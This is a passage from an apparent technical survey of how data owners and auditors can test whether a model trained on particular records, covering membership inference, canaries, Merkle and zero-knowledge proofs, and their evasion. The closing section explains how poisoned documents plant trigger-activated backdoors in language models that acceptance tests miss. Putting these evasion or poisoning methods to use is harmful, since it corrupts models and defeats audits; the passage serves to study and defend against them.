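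An accused model owner could also try to rebut a membership claim, a situation that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines. One possible rebuttal is a certificate that training without the disputed record could have produced the same model. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues point out in *What Really is a Member?* (2025) that a dishonest owner could also use such a certificate.

### Random marks planted before publication

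Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns arbitrary records. They accept that an owner who prepares in advance can get a sound test, because she can supply the randomness herself. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Such a planted string is a canary. Later the newspaper computes the suspect model's loss on the number it used and on the alternatives it might have used, and ranks them. If it decides beforehand to accuse the trainer only when the true number is among the $k$ lowest losses out of a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible numbers, then

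$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If the model never trained on the randomly drawn number, the draw is independent of the model. Only $k$ numbers can occupy the lowest $k$ places in any model's ranking, so the drawn number lands there with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With a billion possible numbers and $k = 1{,}000$, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The test requires no retraining and no knowledge of what else was in the dataset.

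A newspaper that can't run a billion queries can estimate the rank from a sample of alternatives, but the size of the sample limits the strength of the claim. With 9,999 alternatives, the strongest result it can report is about one in 10,000. It also has to show that it drew the number honestly. Otherwise it could search for a number on which the finished model has a low loss and pretend to have published it. A dated commitment to the number, made before the article appeared, would rule this out.

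The trainer may remove the canary without noticing, since cleaning tools strip odd strings and repeated text. Li and colleagues describe work on "copyright traps", sequences that owners plant in a document so they can detect its use later. Some are fuzzy, varying between copies to survive deduplication. Zhang and colleagues also consider watermarks a sound basis for a test if the owner adds them before release. None of these methods work for the millions of books and pages that their owners published without a mark.

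### Held-out data and guaranteed error rates

An owner with many records can combine weak evidence from each. Dataset inference combines the scores of several membership tests and checks whether they are higher for a suspect collection than for a comparable collection that the model was not trained on. An author might compare her published book with her unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. A trainer that skipped the book may still have collected reviews of it, and because the drafts have no reviews, the book could score higher even though the model was not trained on it.

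The public agency could avoid this objection when it checks for the leaked acceptance test. It could write 2,000 questions, choose 1,000 at random for the test, and keep the other 1,000 secret. Because the split is random, the two halves differ only by chance in date, style and difficulty. If the contractor's model has a clearly lower loss on the test questions, and the agency never published them, the leak is the obvious explanation. Few copyright owners can make this comparison, because they rarely decide at random what to publish.

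Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, try to produce something a copyright owner needs more, a list of particular works with a guaranteed limit on the share of errors. They start with $n$ calibration texts that the model certainly never saw. For each suspect text $j$ they compute

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration texts that score at least as familiar as } j\}}{n+1}$$

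A small $p_j$ means that few unseen texts look as familiar to the model as suspect text $j$. The method then estimates what share of the suspect texts the trainer used, scales the values by that estimate, sorts them, and applies a standard statistical procedure to decide how far down the list to go. The guarantee covers the share of wrong entries on the final list, so it directly addresses the base-rate problem in the archive example.

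In one experiment, the method aimed to keep wrong identifications to 5% of the texts it listed. The actual figure was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for a rival method. However, the lists are very short. With a 10% target on one benchmark, the method found between 0.5% and 5.9% of the texts that were in the training data, depending on the model and the score. At those rates, if a trainer had used 1,000 of a publisher's books, the list would include between 5 and 59 of them. Allowing half the list to be wrong raised the share found to 86% for one model, but few publishers would want to sue using a list with that many errors.

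The guarantee also assumes that the calibration texts come from the same distribution as the unused suspect texts. In a benchmark, this can be arranged by drawing both from one pool. A publisher who calibrates on this year's books and tests last decade's is again comparing texts from different dates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch may invalidate the guarantee. Their method therefore addresses the base-rate problem better than it addresses the objection from Zhang and colleagues.

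### Text that the model reproduces

An owner may not need a statistical test if the model outputs her text. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of long passages as sound evidence of training, because a model that never trained on several paragraphs of a novel has a negligible chance of producing them word for word. The passage works somewhat like an unplanned canary, but it gives no exact error bound because the novelist didn't choose her words at random. Such a bound is hardly necessary when the passage is long and unusual.

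Extraction is weaker evidence when the passage is shorter or better known. A famous opening line, for example, appears in thousands of other documents. Mangaokar and colleagues cite research showing that language models can complete some texts that appeared in their training data only in altered or partial form. Extraction therefore shows that the wording entered the training data in some form, possibly as a long quotation on a fan site.

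The n-gram coverage test falls between extraction and ordinary membership inference because it counts partial matches. It separated famous older books from books published after 2023 with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 on three versions of GPT-3.5. But famous older books are also quoted more often than new ones, so these figures probably overstate how well the test would work on an obscure novel. Hallinan and colleagues found lower scores for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 when they compared versions of the same articles, and they suggest that such tests work less well on newer models.

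### Rewritten and poisoned training data

So far the trainer has done nothing to evade the tests. Ertan and colleagues set up their study as a dispute between a prosecutor who can only query the model, an accused trainer who may rewrite the text before training, and a judge who can't see the dataset. They had other language models paraphrase the training documents, then repeated the nine tests on models fine-tuned on the paraphrases.

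Paraphrasing the training text lowered the best test's AUC on Wikipedia text from 0.90 to 0.75, and to 0.57 when the paraphrasing also removed names, numbers and dates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of members the test caught fell from 16% to 7% and then 2%. The models still learned from the paraphrased text. On 325 questions graded by a panel of language models, the base model scored 47.8 points, the ordinary fine-tuned models averaged 49.5, and the models trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8, though none of these differences is large.

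Paraphrasing worked less well when Ertan and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, with membership tests reaching AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. They argue that a judge has to set a threshold, and that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any threshold unstable. That is a fair objection to treating the scores as proof that a particular text was used, but an AUC of 0.8 would still interest an investigator. A trainer who paraphrases a pirated book also has to copy it first.

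Mangaokar and colleagues studied a scenario in which the trainer is honest but an outsider plants text on the web to make the membership test give the wrong answer. A disgruntled author could make it look as if a company had trained on her novel, or a saboteur could hide that a company had included the minority-group records it promised to include. To avoid disputes about exact copies, they counted a record as a member if the training data contained something sufficiently close to it, under several definitions of closeness.

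They fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on 100,000 background texts and 500 test records, with planted substitutes among them. Under one definition, which counts texts as close if they share a run of seven tokens, the best test's AUC fell from 0.647 to 0.089, meaning it gave the wrong answer for most pairs. Dataset inference, which should give a low p-value for members and a high one for non-members, failed in the same way. Poisoning raised its p-value for members from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered its p-value for non-members from 0.952 to below 0.001.

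They also proved a trade-off. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a test's advantage over guessing on clean data, and $A_{\text{poisoned}}$ its advantage after the attack. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{poisoned}} \le \delta^{*}$$

where $\delta^{*}$ measures how imperfectly the planted text imitates the effect of the text it stands in for. If the imitation is nearly perfect, $\delta^{*}$ is close to zero, and any skill the test has on clean data becomes an equal tendency to be wrong on poisoned data. This fits the experiment, where the most accurate test suffered most.

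The formal model assumes that the attacker sees the training set before choosing what to replace, which is a strong assumption for a stranger on the web. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, because pretraining would have cost too much. The finding is therefore best read as a warning about contested cases, in which someone has a motive to fake a result.

### The order of the training data

A developer who suspects a rival of building on its model is better placed than the novelist, because it has its own training record. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on language models retaining later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The developer measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to a sample of the developer's training examples, then computes the rank correlation between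 likelihood and position in the training run. Because developers normally shuffle their data, an unrelated model's likelihoods can correlate with that order only by chance.

Because the shuffle was random, the developer can compute exactly the probability of getting such a result by chance, whatever the data contains. This meets Zhang and colleagues' objection in the same way as a canary does, without requiring the developer to alter its data. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can detect them by testing a great many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried more than 40 models fine-tuned by others from the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had damaged the model badly, so a copier could escape detection by fine-tuning only if it accepted a much worse model.

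This would help the agency with a problem that repeating the run can't solve. If the contractor says it trained from random weights but secretly started from an open model with a published data order, the correlation would reveal it. The test can also expose a false description of a dataset. The documentation of one Pythia model, commonly used to study how training works, says that duplicates were removed from its training data. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's likelihoods follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

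The developer must have fixed the order before it saw the suspect model. Otherwise, it could sort its data by that model's likelihoods and present the result as its training order. Again, an early commitment would prevent this. A novelist can't run the test because she doesn't know where her book fell in any developer's training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who won't publish their data could disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check claims that one model descends from another.

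### What the results could support in a dispute

| Evidence | What it could support | The trainer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss on one record | A suspicion worth investigating | Nobody knows the false-positive rate, and similar texts are everywhere |
| Dataset inference | The trainer used part of a collection | The comparison texts differ in date, style or fame |
| A list with a guaranteed error rate | Most of the listed works were used | The calibration texts were not comparable |
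| A random canary | Text carrying the mark reached the training data | Someone else republished the marked text |
| Long verbatim output | The wording was in the training data, and the model can reproduce it | The passage is widely quoted |
| Correlation with training order | The model descends from a particular run | The developer chose the order afterwards |

US courts admit technical evidence only if it is reliable, and in a civil case they usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A flagged article in the four-million-article archive has only a one-in-six chance of being a real case, so it would fail that standard even if everyone agreed on the error rates. Given the same result, a judge might still order the trainer to hand over records, because such an order requires less certainty. Ertan and colleagues note that the court in *Bartz* relied on documents and Anthropic's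 admissions, without technical analysis of the model's behavior.

These tests do little to clear an innocent trainer. We would expect a high loss on the novel if the trainer never used it, but also if the trainer paraphrased it first or used it once early in a long run.

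## Proving that a record was or was not in the declared dataset

A trainer that never used the novel needs better evidence of this than the model's high loss on it. If the trainer committed to its dataset before training, it can prove to the novelist that her book is not in that dataset, with a negligible chance of a false proof. But this does not prove that the model was never trained on her book, which is what she wants to know.

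### How a Merkle tree proves membership

To build a Merkle tree, the trainer hashes every record and places the results in a row. These are the leaves. The trainer then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, the root. With eight records whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_8$, part of the calculation is

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

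where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The root is the commitment. Changing any record changes its leaf, every hash above that leaf, and the root.

Suppose the novel is the third record. To prove this, the trainer sends the novelist $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. She hashes her own copy to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and works her way up to the root. If her result matches the published root, the novel is in the dataset, because the trainer could fake the path only by finding two inputs with the same hash. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the path. For the contractor's million documents, a path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

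The novelist should get the root from the agency, not the trainer. Otherwise the trainer could commit to two datasets and answer each owner using whichever one suits it.

### Proving absence with sorted hashes

If the leaves are in no particular order, the trainer can prove that a record is absent only by showing all of them. Sorting the hashes before building the tree solves this. Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that hashes have two digits and the eight leaves are

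$$07,\ 15,\ 23,\ 38,\ 52,\ 61,\ 77,\ 90$$

The novel's hash is 45. The trainer sends the novelist the two leaves on either side of it, 38 and 52, with a path for each:

- for 38, the path is the leaf 23, the hash of the pair (07, 15), and the hash covering the right half of the tree;
- for 52, it is the leaf 61, the hash of the pair (77, 90), and the hash covering the left half.

She computes the root from each path and compares it with the published one. The left and right turns along a path also give the leaf's position, so she knows that 38 is fourth and 52 is fifth. No leaf lies between them, so if the list is sorted, 45 is not in it.

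Nothing she has received shows that the leaves are sorted. A dishonest trainer could put the novel's hash, 45, in the last place instead of 90 and build the tree from that list. The leaves 38 and 52 would still be neighbours and both their paths would lead to the root, so the proof of absence would pass even though 45 is the eighth leaf.

Someone who can see the whole list therefore has to check the order of the leaves when the trainer commits. In Sun and Zhang's setting that would be the agency, since each data owner sees only two leaves. The agency needs only the hashes, not the documents. Alternatively, the trainer could prove in zero knowledge that each leaf is smaller than the next. If an endorsement covers the training but not the order of the leaves, every later proof of absence is worthless.

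The novelist also learns the hashes of two records that belong to other people, and could use them to test guesses about what those records contain. Mixing a secret random number into each hash would prevent this, but then she couldn't compute the hash of her own novel to look it up.

### Using the hash as an address

Another kind of tree needs no sorting. The trainer reads each hash as a list of directions, with 0 for left and 1 for right, so every possible hash has its own place. With SHA-256, the tree has 256 levels. Almost all of it is empty, but the trainer doesn't have to build the empty branches because each gets a standard value. To prove that the novel is absent, the trainer follows the directions in the novel's hash and shows that they lead into an empty branch.

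The agency still has to make sure that the training used only records stored at their own addresses. Otherwise, a trainer could store the novel at an address that belongs to another hash and train on it from there.

Sun and Zhang don't describe the layout of their tree, but their measurements suggest that they used hashes as addresses. They tested membership proofs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures with 50,000 in its training set. Members came from that set and non-members from the separate test set. With SHA-256 and 1,000 queries, the proof contained 7,163 hashes and took 53 milliseconds to verify when none of the pictures was a member. When all of them were, it contained 246,158 hashes and took 17 seconds. They also tried two older hash functions:

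| Hash function | Length of a hash | Hashes per query, all members | Hashes per query, no members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 118 | 7.1 |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 150 | 7.0 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 246 | 7.2 |

In a sorted tree of 50,000 leaves, a path has about 16 hashes whatever the hash function, and a proof of absence is larger than a proof of membership because it needs two paths. Here proofs of membership are far larger than proofs of absence, and each figure for members is ten less than the length of the hash in bits. We would expect this if every path runs through all the levels and 1,000 paths share roughly the top ten, since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. With only ten queries, the SHA-256 figure rises to 253 per member, which also fits because ten paths share only about three levels.

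This would explain Sun and Zhang's claim that the time to check a proof does not grow with the dataset. A membership path has 256 levels whether the dataset holds fifty thousand records or fifty billion. Proofs of absence seem to stop at the first empty branch, so they would grow by about one hash each time the dataset doubles, up to a maximum of 256. Most of the hashes in a membership proof would be standard values for empty branches, which the trainer doesn't need to send, so a better implementation could probably make the proofs much shorter.

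Sun and Zhang report that their proofs were always correct, while the membership inference method they compare with reached at most 63.7% accuracy. These figures measure different things, because the proofs cover only the committed dataset. If a trainer secretly trained on a thousand extra pictures, every proof that they are absent from the commitment would be correct, but none would reveal that they were used. A membership test with 63.7% accuracy would have some chance of detecting them.

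### Hiding everything except the answer

Ordinary trees reveal a little about the rest of the dataset. For example, in a tree that uses hashes as addresses, the depth of the first empty branch reveals roughly how many records there are. A zero-knowledge set, invented by Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian, reveals only whether the queried record is in the set.

The scheme uses a tree of fixed depth in which every node is a commitment. The owner of the set can open each commitment above a real record in only one way. The owner places commitments with a trapdoor at the edges of the empty regions. The trapdoor is a secret that lets the owner open them to any value. When someone asks about an absent record, the owner uses the trapdoor to make up a path down to that record's address, ending in a zero that means "absent". The path is as long as a real one, so it doesn't show where the empty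 region began. The owner can't do this for a record that is present, because no commitment above that record has a trapdoor.

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses zero-knowledge sets to settle a dispute between a bank and a company that may have trained on its stolen customer records. (The author is a different Sharma from the one who co-wrote *Training Witnesses*.) The bank can't simply hand its records to an auditor, because European data protection law restricts what it may use them for. The protocol works as follows:

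1. The bank publishes a commitment to its customer records, in the form of a zero-knowledge set.
2. Before training, the trainer publishes two sets of commitments to its own data, one for each column of the table (income, age and so on) and one for each row, meaning each customer.
3. The trainer proves, using the column commitments, that it carried out the training steps correctly.
4. The bank uses each row commitment as a key, and proves to the auditor whether that key is in its set.

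The auditor learns which training records match the bank's without seeing any of the records. This reverses the roles in Sun and Zhang's protocol, where the trainer holds the set and the data owner queries it.

Each proof of membership is about 20 kilobytes and takes about 4.5 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the size of the bank's dataset. Proofs of absence took about 11.5 milliseconds in the same experiment, though timings elsewhere in the thesis differ somewhat. The bank has to produce a proof for every record the trainer used. For a million records, nearly all of them absent from the bank's set, the auditor would receive about 20 gigabytes of proofs and spend roughly three hours checking them on one processor core.

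In the experiment, the trainer had 4,096 records of credit card customers, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank. The auditor identified all of the bank's records. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody tried to cheat, and Sharma says that the outcome was expected. The experiment included no forged proofs, so the argument that proofs are hard to forge rests on the mathematics.

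It also assumes that the column commitments and the row commitments encode the same data, which the protocol does not prove. A dishonest trainer could commit to the stolen records by column and to harmless records by row. The proof of training would pass because the trainer really did train on the stolen columns, and the search for the bank's customers would find nothing because it covers only the harmless rows. Until this gap is closed, the auditor has to trust the trainer that the two sets of commitments match. The thesis acknowledges the gap and makes closing it the top priority for future work.

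The way the protocol matches records creates two other weaknesses. First, the bank and the trainer must compute the same key for the same customer without talking to each other, so the key can't contain secret randomness. Anyone who can guess a customer's details can compute the key and look for it in the trainer's public list. This matters for records made up of a few yes-or-no answers, though hardly at all for records with many precise amounts. Second, a match shows that both parties held an identical record, but it doesn't prove theft, because the trainer might have bought the record lawfully from a broker.

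### What ZKPROV ties to an authorised dataset

Proving things about every record and every training step is expensive. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, skip the training steps and try to link a model's answers to an approved dataset as a whole. An authority, such as a hospital, computes the root of a tree over its dataset and signs it together with a description of the data. A provider fine-tunes a language model on the dataset. When a user asks a question, the provider returns an answer and a zero-knowledge proof of four statements:

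- the authority's signature on the dataset's root and description is valid;
- the committed weight change $\Delta W$ equals the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, $W - W_0$;
- for each layer $j$, a number $B_j$ equals $\langle \Delta W_j, v_j \rangle$, the result of multiplying the weight change by a vector $v_j$, entry by entry, and adding up;
- a hash ties the signed description to this particular question and answer.

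The provider derives the random-looking vectors $v_j$ from the secret randomness in its commitments to the signature and the description. This connects the dataset to the weights. The paper presents the result as a statistical guarantee that only a model exposed to the claimed dataset could have these weights.

The four statements don't support that. Suppose a provider obtains the hospital's signed description of its cancer records, but fine-tunes the model on posts scraped from a health forum. It computes $\Delta W$ from the forum model, derives the vectors from the genuine signature, and multiplies. The signature is valid, and the subtraction, multiplication and hash are all correct. The proof passes because none of the four statements covers whether training on the hospital's records produced $\Delta W$.

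The paper's soundness theorem doesn't rule this out, because under its definition, a proof is forged only if it uses a description that the authority never signed. The theorem does show that a provider can't invent an approved dataset or alter the description of a real one. But users must still trust the provider that the model was trained on that dataset and that the committed weights produced the answer, because the proof shows neither. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their system with proofs of training and proofs of correct inference, which would prove both but add the overhead they were trying to avoid.

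The saving is large. For a model with 32 layers, the proof took about 1.5 seconds to generate and 1.1 seconds to verify on a laptop, though the same paper lists 122 seconds for generation in a comparison with other systems. The result applies only to the dataset as a whole, so a patient who wants to know whether the hospital's dataset contained her record would need a separate membership proof.

### Changed characters and cut-up text

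Even with a perfect proof, the novelist and the trainer may disagree about what counts as her novel. If the contractor changed one comma in each of the 40,000 articles it copied from the subscription archive, every hash would change, and the contractor could truthfully prove that none of the publisher's articles is in its dataset. The bank in the Delft protocol has the same problem, because a thief who added one dollar to every credit limit might leave the auditor with no matches unless rounding removed the difference.

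Even when a trainer is honest, the hash of a text it used can fail to match any record in the declared dataset. Trainers routinely strip page numbers, replace curly quotation marks and fix broken characters, and they often cut long texts into pieces. The hash of a whole novel, for example, won't match any record in a dataset that stores the novel as 300 pieces.

The agency can deal with the innocent changes by requiring a standard form, such as lower case with no punctuation, before anyone computes a hash. The trainer can deal with the cutting by committing to every run of, say, 50 tokens instead of whole documents. A novel of 100,000 tokens has nearly 100,000 such runs, and the trainer would have to prove that each one is absent. For a dataset of 8.8 billion tokens, the size of the small GPT-2 run described earlier, each proof would need a path of about 33 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.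 The novelist would receive around 100 megabytes in total, which is manageable.

Liu and Sharma use a related method that logs the data in each training update with two hashes. A secure hash makes any later change to the batch detectable. A "rolling" hash, which takes little computation to update as it moves along a text, lets a verifier search for any fragment. Running the whole system increased the training time of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%.

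The choice of run length is partly a policy decision, because runs that are too short will match common phrases everywhere, while runs that are too long will miss a text if one word in every paragraph has been changed. Mangaokar and colleagues argue that a company can rule out related records only if both sides have agreed on what "related" means. In their example, the company wants to show that its training data has nothing to do with an author's novels about a character called Larry Lobster. A rule based on matching runs of 50 tokens would flag a review that quotes a long passage from one of those novels, but not a detailed plot summary.

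Membership inference has the opposite weakness, because near-copies can raise a text's score. According to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), a high score therefore can't prove a claim about a particular licensed text.

### Paraphrases, translations and synthetic text

No standard form will match a paraphrase to its original. If the contractor has a language model reword each article, the dataset may share no run of 50 tokens with the archive, and every proof of absence will then pass. A model trained on the dataset can still learn the facts in the articles, as the models in Ertan and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment did.

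A translation is an even clearer case, because it may share almost no words with the original, yet copyright law generally requires the author's permission to translate a work. If the trainer translated a pirated copy, the reasoning in *Bartz* suggests that the trainer could be liable for downloading that copy, even if the proof that the original is absent from the dataset is correct.

One could compare meanings instead of words. Some models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even across languages. The trainer could commit to these lists and prove that none lies within a certain distance of the novel's. But the parties would have to agree on the model and the distance, and a trainer who knew both could reword the text until its list fell just outside that distance. A distance large enough to prevent this would probably also include unrelated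 novels with similar plots.

The contractor could use the forbidden archive more indirectly by training on synthetic text derived from it. It could train a first model on the archive, have that model write a million questions and answers about welfare rules, and train the delivered model on those. Or it could paste each article into a prompt, ask for a quiz, and train on the quizzes. In both cases the declared dataset contains no article from the archive and perhaps no sentence resembling any in it.

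People can do the same thing by hand, as LegalEase and its subcontractor did when they turned Westlaw's headnotes into questions for ROSS. ROSS could have committed to the resulting memos and proved that the exact text of nearly any headnote was absent. That proof would have been accurate, but it would not have shown whether the memos were derived from the headnotes.

To deal with such cases, the agency needs the history of each record as well as its hash. A synthetic record should list the model that wrote it, the prompt, and any source text in the prompt. If the trainer makes a cryptographic commitment to that list, the agency can detect later changes to it. But the commitment doesn't show that the list was complete to begin with, so a dishonest trainer can still leave out the article or claim that a person wrote the text.

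### An undeclared base model

The contractor could also hide its use of the archive by starting from weights already trained on it, just as it could hide the leaked test. It would then declare only the million clean documents it used for fine-tuning, and every membership and non-membership proof about that dataset would be correct.

A commitment to the starting weights helps with part of this. ZKPROV includes one, and Liu and Sharma's verifier receives the full starting state, so the trainer can't later claim to have started from different weights. If the trainer declares random starting weights, the verifier can regenerate them from the seed and compare. But if the trainer declares a pretrained model, the verifier learns which model it was but not what data it was trained on. The novelist would have to ask the company that trained the base model the same question, and that company may have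 kept no commitment to its dataset.

We can describe what she is really asking about with a recursive definition. Let $U(W)$ be everything that went into the weights $W$, directly or indirectly:

$$U(W) = D \;\cup\; U(W_0) \;\cup\; \bigcup_{d \in D} U(d)$$

Here $D$ is the data the trainer actually used, $W_0$ is the starting weights, and $U(d)$ is whatever went into making the record $d$, including the training data of any model that wrote it. If the starting weights were random, $U(W_0)$ is empty. A proof of absence covers only the first of the three terms, and only if $D$ equals the committed dataset.

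Taken literally, $U(W)$ is too large to be useful. It includes every book that influenced anyone who wrote a page in the dataset. Because so much of the web now comes from language models, it probably also includes most of the books those models trained on. The agency has to decide which links count. It could count machine rewriting of a known source and ignore the ordinary influence of one writer on another, though the LegalEase memos show that human rewriting sometimes matters too.

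### Why "not in the committed set" differs from "not used"

A trainer can train on data it left out of the committed dataset, or commit to data it never used. If it trains on a novel but leaves it out of the commitment, which is data addition, a proof that the novel is absent from the committed dataset is valid but misleading.

The difference also matters to people who want their data included. A company that promised to include records from a minority group could put them in the committed dataset, prove that they are there, and then skip them during training. The Delft protocol has a mild form of this problem. It hides which records each training step used, so the auditor learns that a bank customer's record is in the committed dataset but not whether any step used it.

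Liu and Sharma avoid part of the difficulty by searching the log of updates instead of a declared dataset. If the log is accurate, a fragment appears in it if and only if the training used that fragment. The search still can't show what the base model was trained on, because the log covers only the current run. It also misses paraphrases, because a paraphrase has a different hash from the original, in a log just as in a tree.

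A trainer might also look in the model itself for evidence that a dataset wasn't used, which ordinary membership tests can't provide. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a test for this. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the disputed text with those from a reference model known not to have trained on it. The test reliably recognised unused datasets in the paper's experiments. It doesn't depend on an honest commitment, because it examines the finished model. But it applies to whole datasets, so it would suit the publisher with four million articles better than the novelist with one book. Someone must also have already established the reference model's training history.

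## Low-quality data and deliberate poisoning

Even if the contractor obtained all one million documents lawfully and can prove that its committed dataset matches what it declared, the agency still doesn't know whether the documents are any good. Sun and Zhang ask the trainer to prove that its data meets a quality standard, but someone has to choose that standard. A dataset that meets a sensible standard can still contain examples that plant a backdoor in the model.

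### Quality depends on the purpose

A list of bird names from 1838 is good training data for a model that reads old letters and bad data for one that helps birdwatchers. A definition of quality therefore has to include the purpose. One option is to use the loss that the finished model will have on the questions people actually ask it:

$$R_P(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P,\; r}\big[\,\ell(A(D;r);\, x, y)\,\big]$$

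Here $P$ is the distribution of questions $x$ and correct answers $y$ that will arise when the model is used, $\ell$ is the model's loss on one such pair, and the average is also over the randomness $r$. A dataset $D$ is low-quality for $P$ if $R_P(D)$ is well above what the trainer could have achieved with other data it could reasonably have obtained. People will disagree about what is reasonable, as they do about quality clauses in contracts.

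The agency's dataset could fail in several familiar ways:

- Some answers are wrong, perhaps because they give last year's income limit.
- Some sources are irrelevant, such as the welfare rules of another country.
- Four hundred websites copied the same leaflet, so it carries far more weight in training than the statute it summarises.
- The acceptance test leaked into the training data.
- Language models wrote much of the text, after training on text from earlier language models.

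The leaked test spoils the agency's estimate of $R_P(D)$, though it may not raise $R_P(D)$ itself. The agency can't measure the loss on every future question, so it uses a sample, and the estimate is reliable only if the contractor didn't train on that sample.

Trainers can't compute $R_P(D)$ before training either, so they filter documents by a proxy. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that quality filters typically learn from signals such as a page's resemblance to Wikipedia or its educational value. Such a filter may accept a well-written page with the wrong income limit and reject a badly spelled forum post with the right one. If the contractor proved in zero knowledge that every document scored above a threshold, the agency would learn more about the documents' style than about their accuracy.

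### The same record as a mistake and as an attack

Low quality is a matter of effects, whereas poisoning requires intent: someone must have placed or altered the record deliberately. The same record can be either:

| What the dataset contains | As a mistake | As an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A page that gives an income limit of $1,200 instead of $2,100 | A clerk swapped two digits | Someone wants eligible people to give up |
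| Code examples with security holes | Beginners posted them on a forum | Someone wants a coding model to write programs that are easy to break into |
| One leaflet 400 times | Other sites copied it because it was useful | A lobby group copied it to drown out other views |
| Photographs of cows, all on grass | Photographers found the cows in fields | Someone deleted the other photographs so that the model would rely on grass |

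The bytes are identical in both versions of each row. Any check that looks only at the data must therefore give the same verdict on the mistake and the attack. The most it can do is shift the odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{attack} \mid D)}{\Pr(\text{mistake} \mid D)} = \frac{\Pr(D \mid \text{attack})}{\Pr(D \mid \text{mistake})} \cdot \frac{\Pr(\text{attack})}{\Pr(\text{mistake})}$$

The first ratio on the right is probably close to one for the swapped digits, but it is enormous for 250 pages in which the same strange phrase precedes a burst of random text. Few people would believe that pattern was accidental. In ordinary cases, an investigator needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as who posted a page, when, and who paid for it.

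*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a US intelligence agency's research programme on backdoors. It reports that models often learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, and that an attacker can sometimes exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones. A backdoor in the finished model is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted it.

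*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, describes a range of cases that differ in how much of the dataset an attacker controls: careless curation without malice, an outsider who contaminates part of the dataset, and an attacker who assembles all of it. The agency would delete the bad records in every case, but an attacker may come back with records that pass the new filter, so what the agency should do next depends on which case it faces.

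### What an attacker may be after

Some attackers want to make the model worse overall. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish this kind of poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from backdoors, which leave normal performance unchanged. An attack on overall accuracy is the easiest to notice because the agency's acceptance test would show a low score.

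An attacker may instead target particular questions. Without a trigger, the agency's model could give wrong answers about disability benefits and correct answers about everything else. Testers would notice this only if they included enough questions on that subject. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a chosen task succeeded more than 80% of the time when 2% of the training data was poisoned, while scores on standard benchmarks did not noticeably drop.

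A backdoor is harder still to notice. If a share $\epsilon$ of the test questions contains the trigger, the test score is

$$S = (1-\epsilon)\,S_{\text{normal}} + \epsilon\, S_{\text{triggered}}$$

The attacker picks a trigger phrase that nobody would put in a test, so $\epsilon$ is zero and the score is the same however badly the model behaves after seeing the phrase.

A model can learn a backdoor from a handful of documents among billions. Roughly, each training step lowers the loss on whatever is in the batch. When a batch includes a planted document, the model has a high loss on the odd text that follows the trigger, and the update makes that text more likely after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to undo this, though Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly weakens if training continues on clean data alone.

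### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the data an attacker controls. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that academic studies often assume an unrealistically large share. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, a trainer could make poisoning harder by collecting more text.

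Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. In the largest pretraining study of poisoning to date, they trained 72 models from scratch on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each containing ordinary text followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They measured success by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant visibly garbled output. With 250 documents the increase was above 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed.

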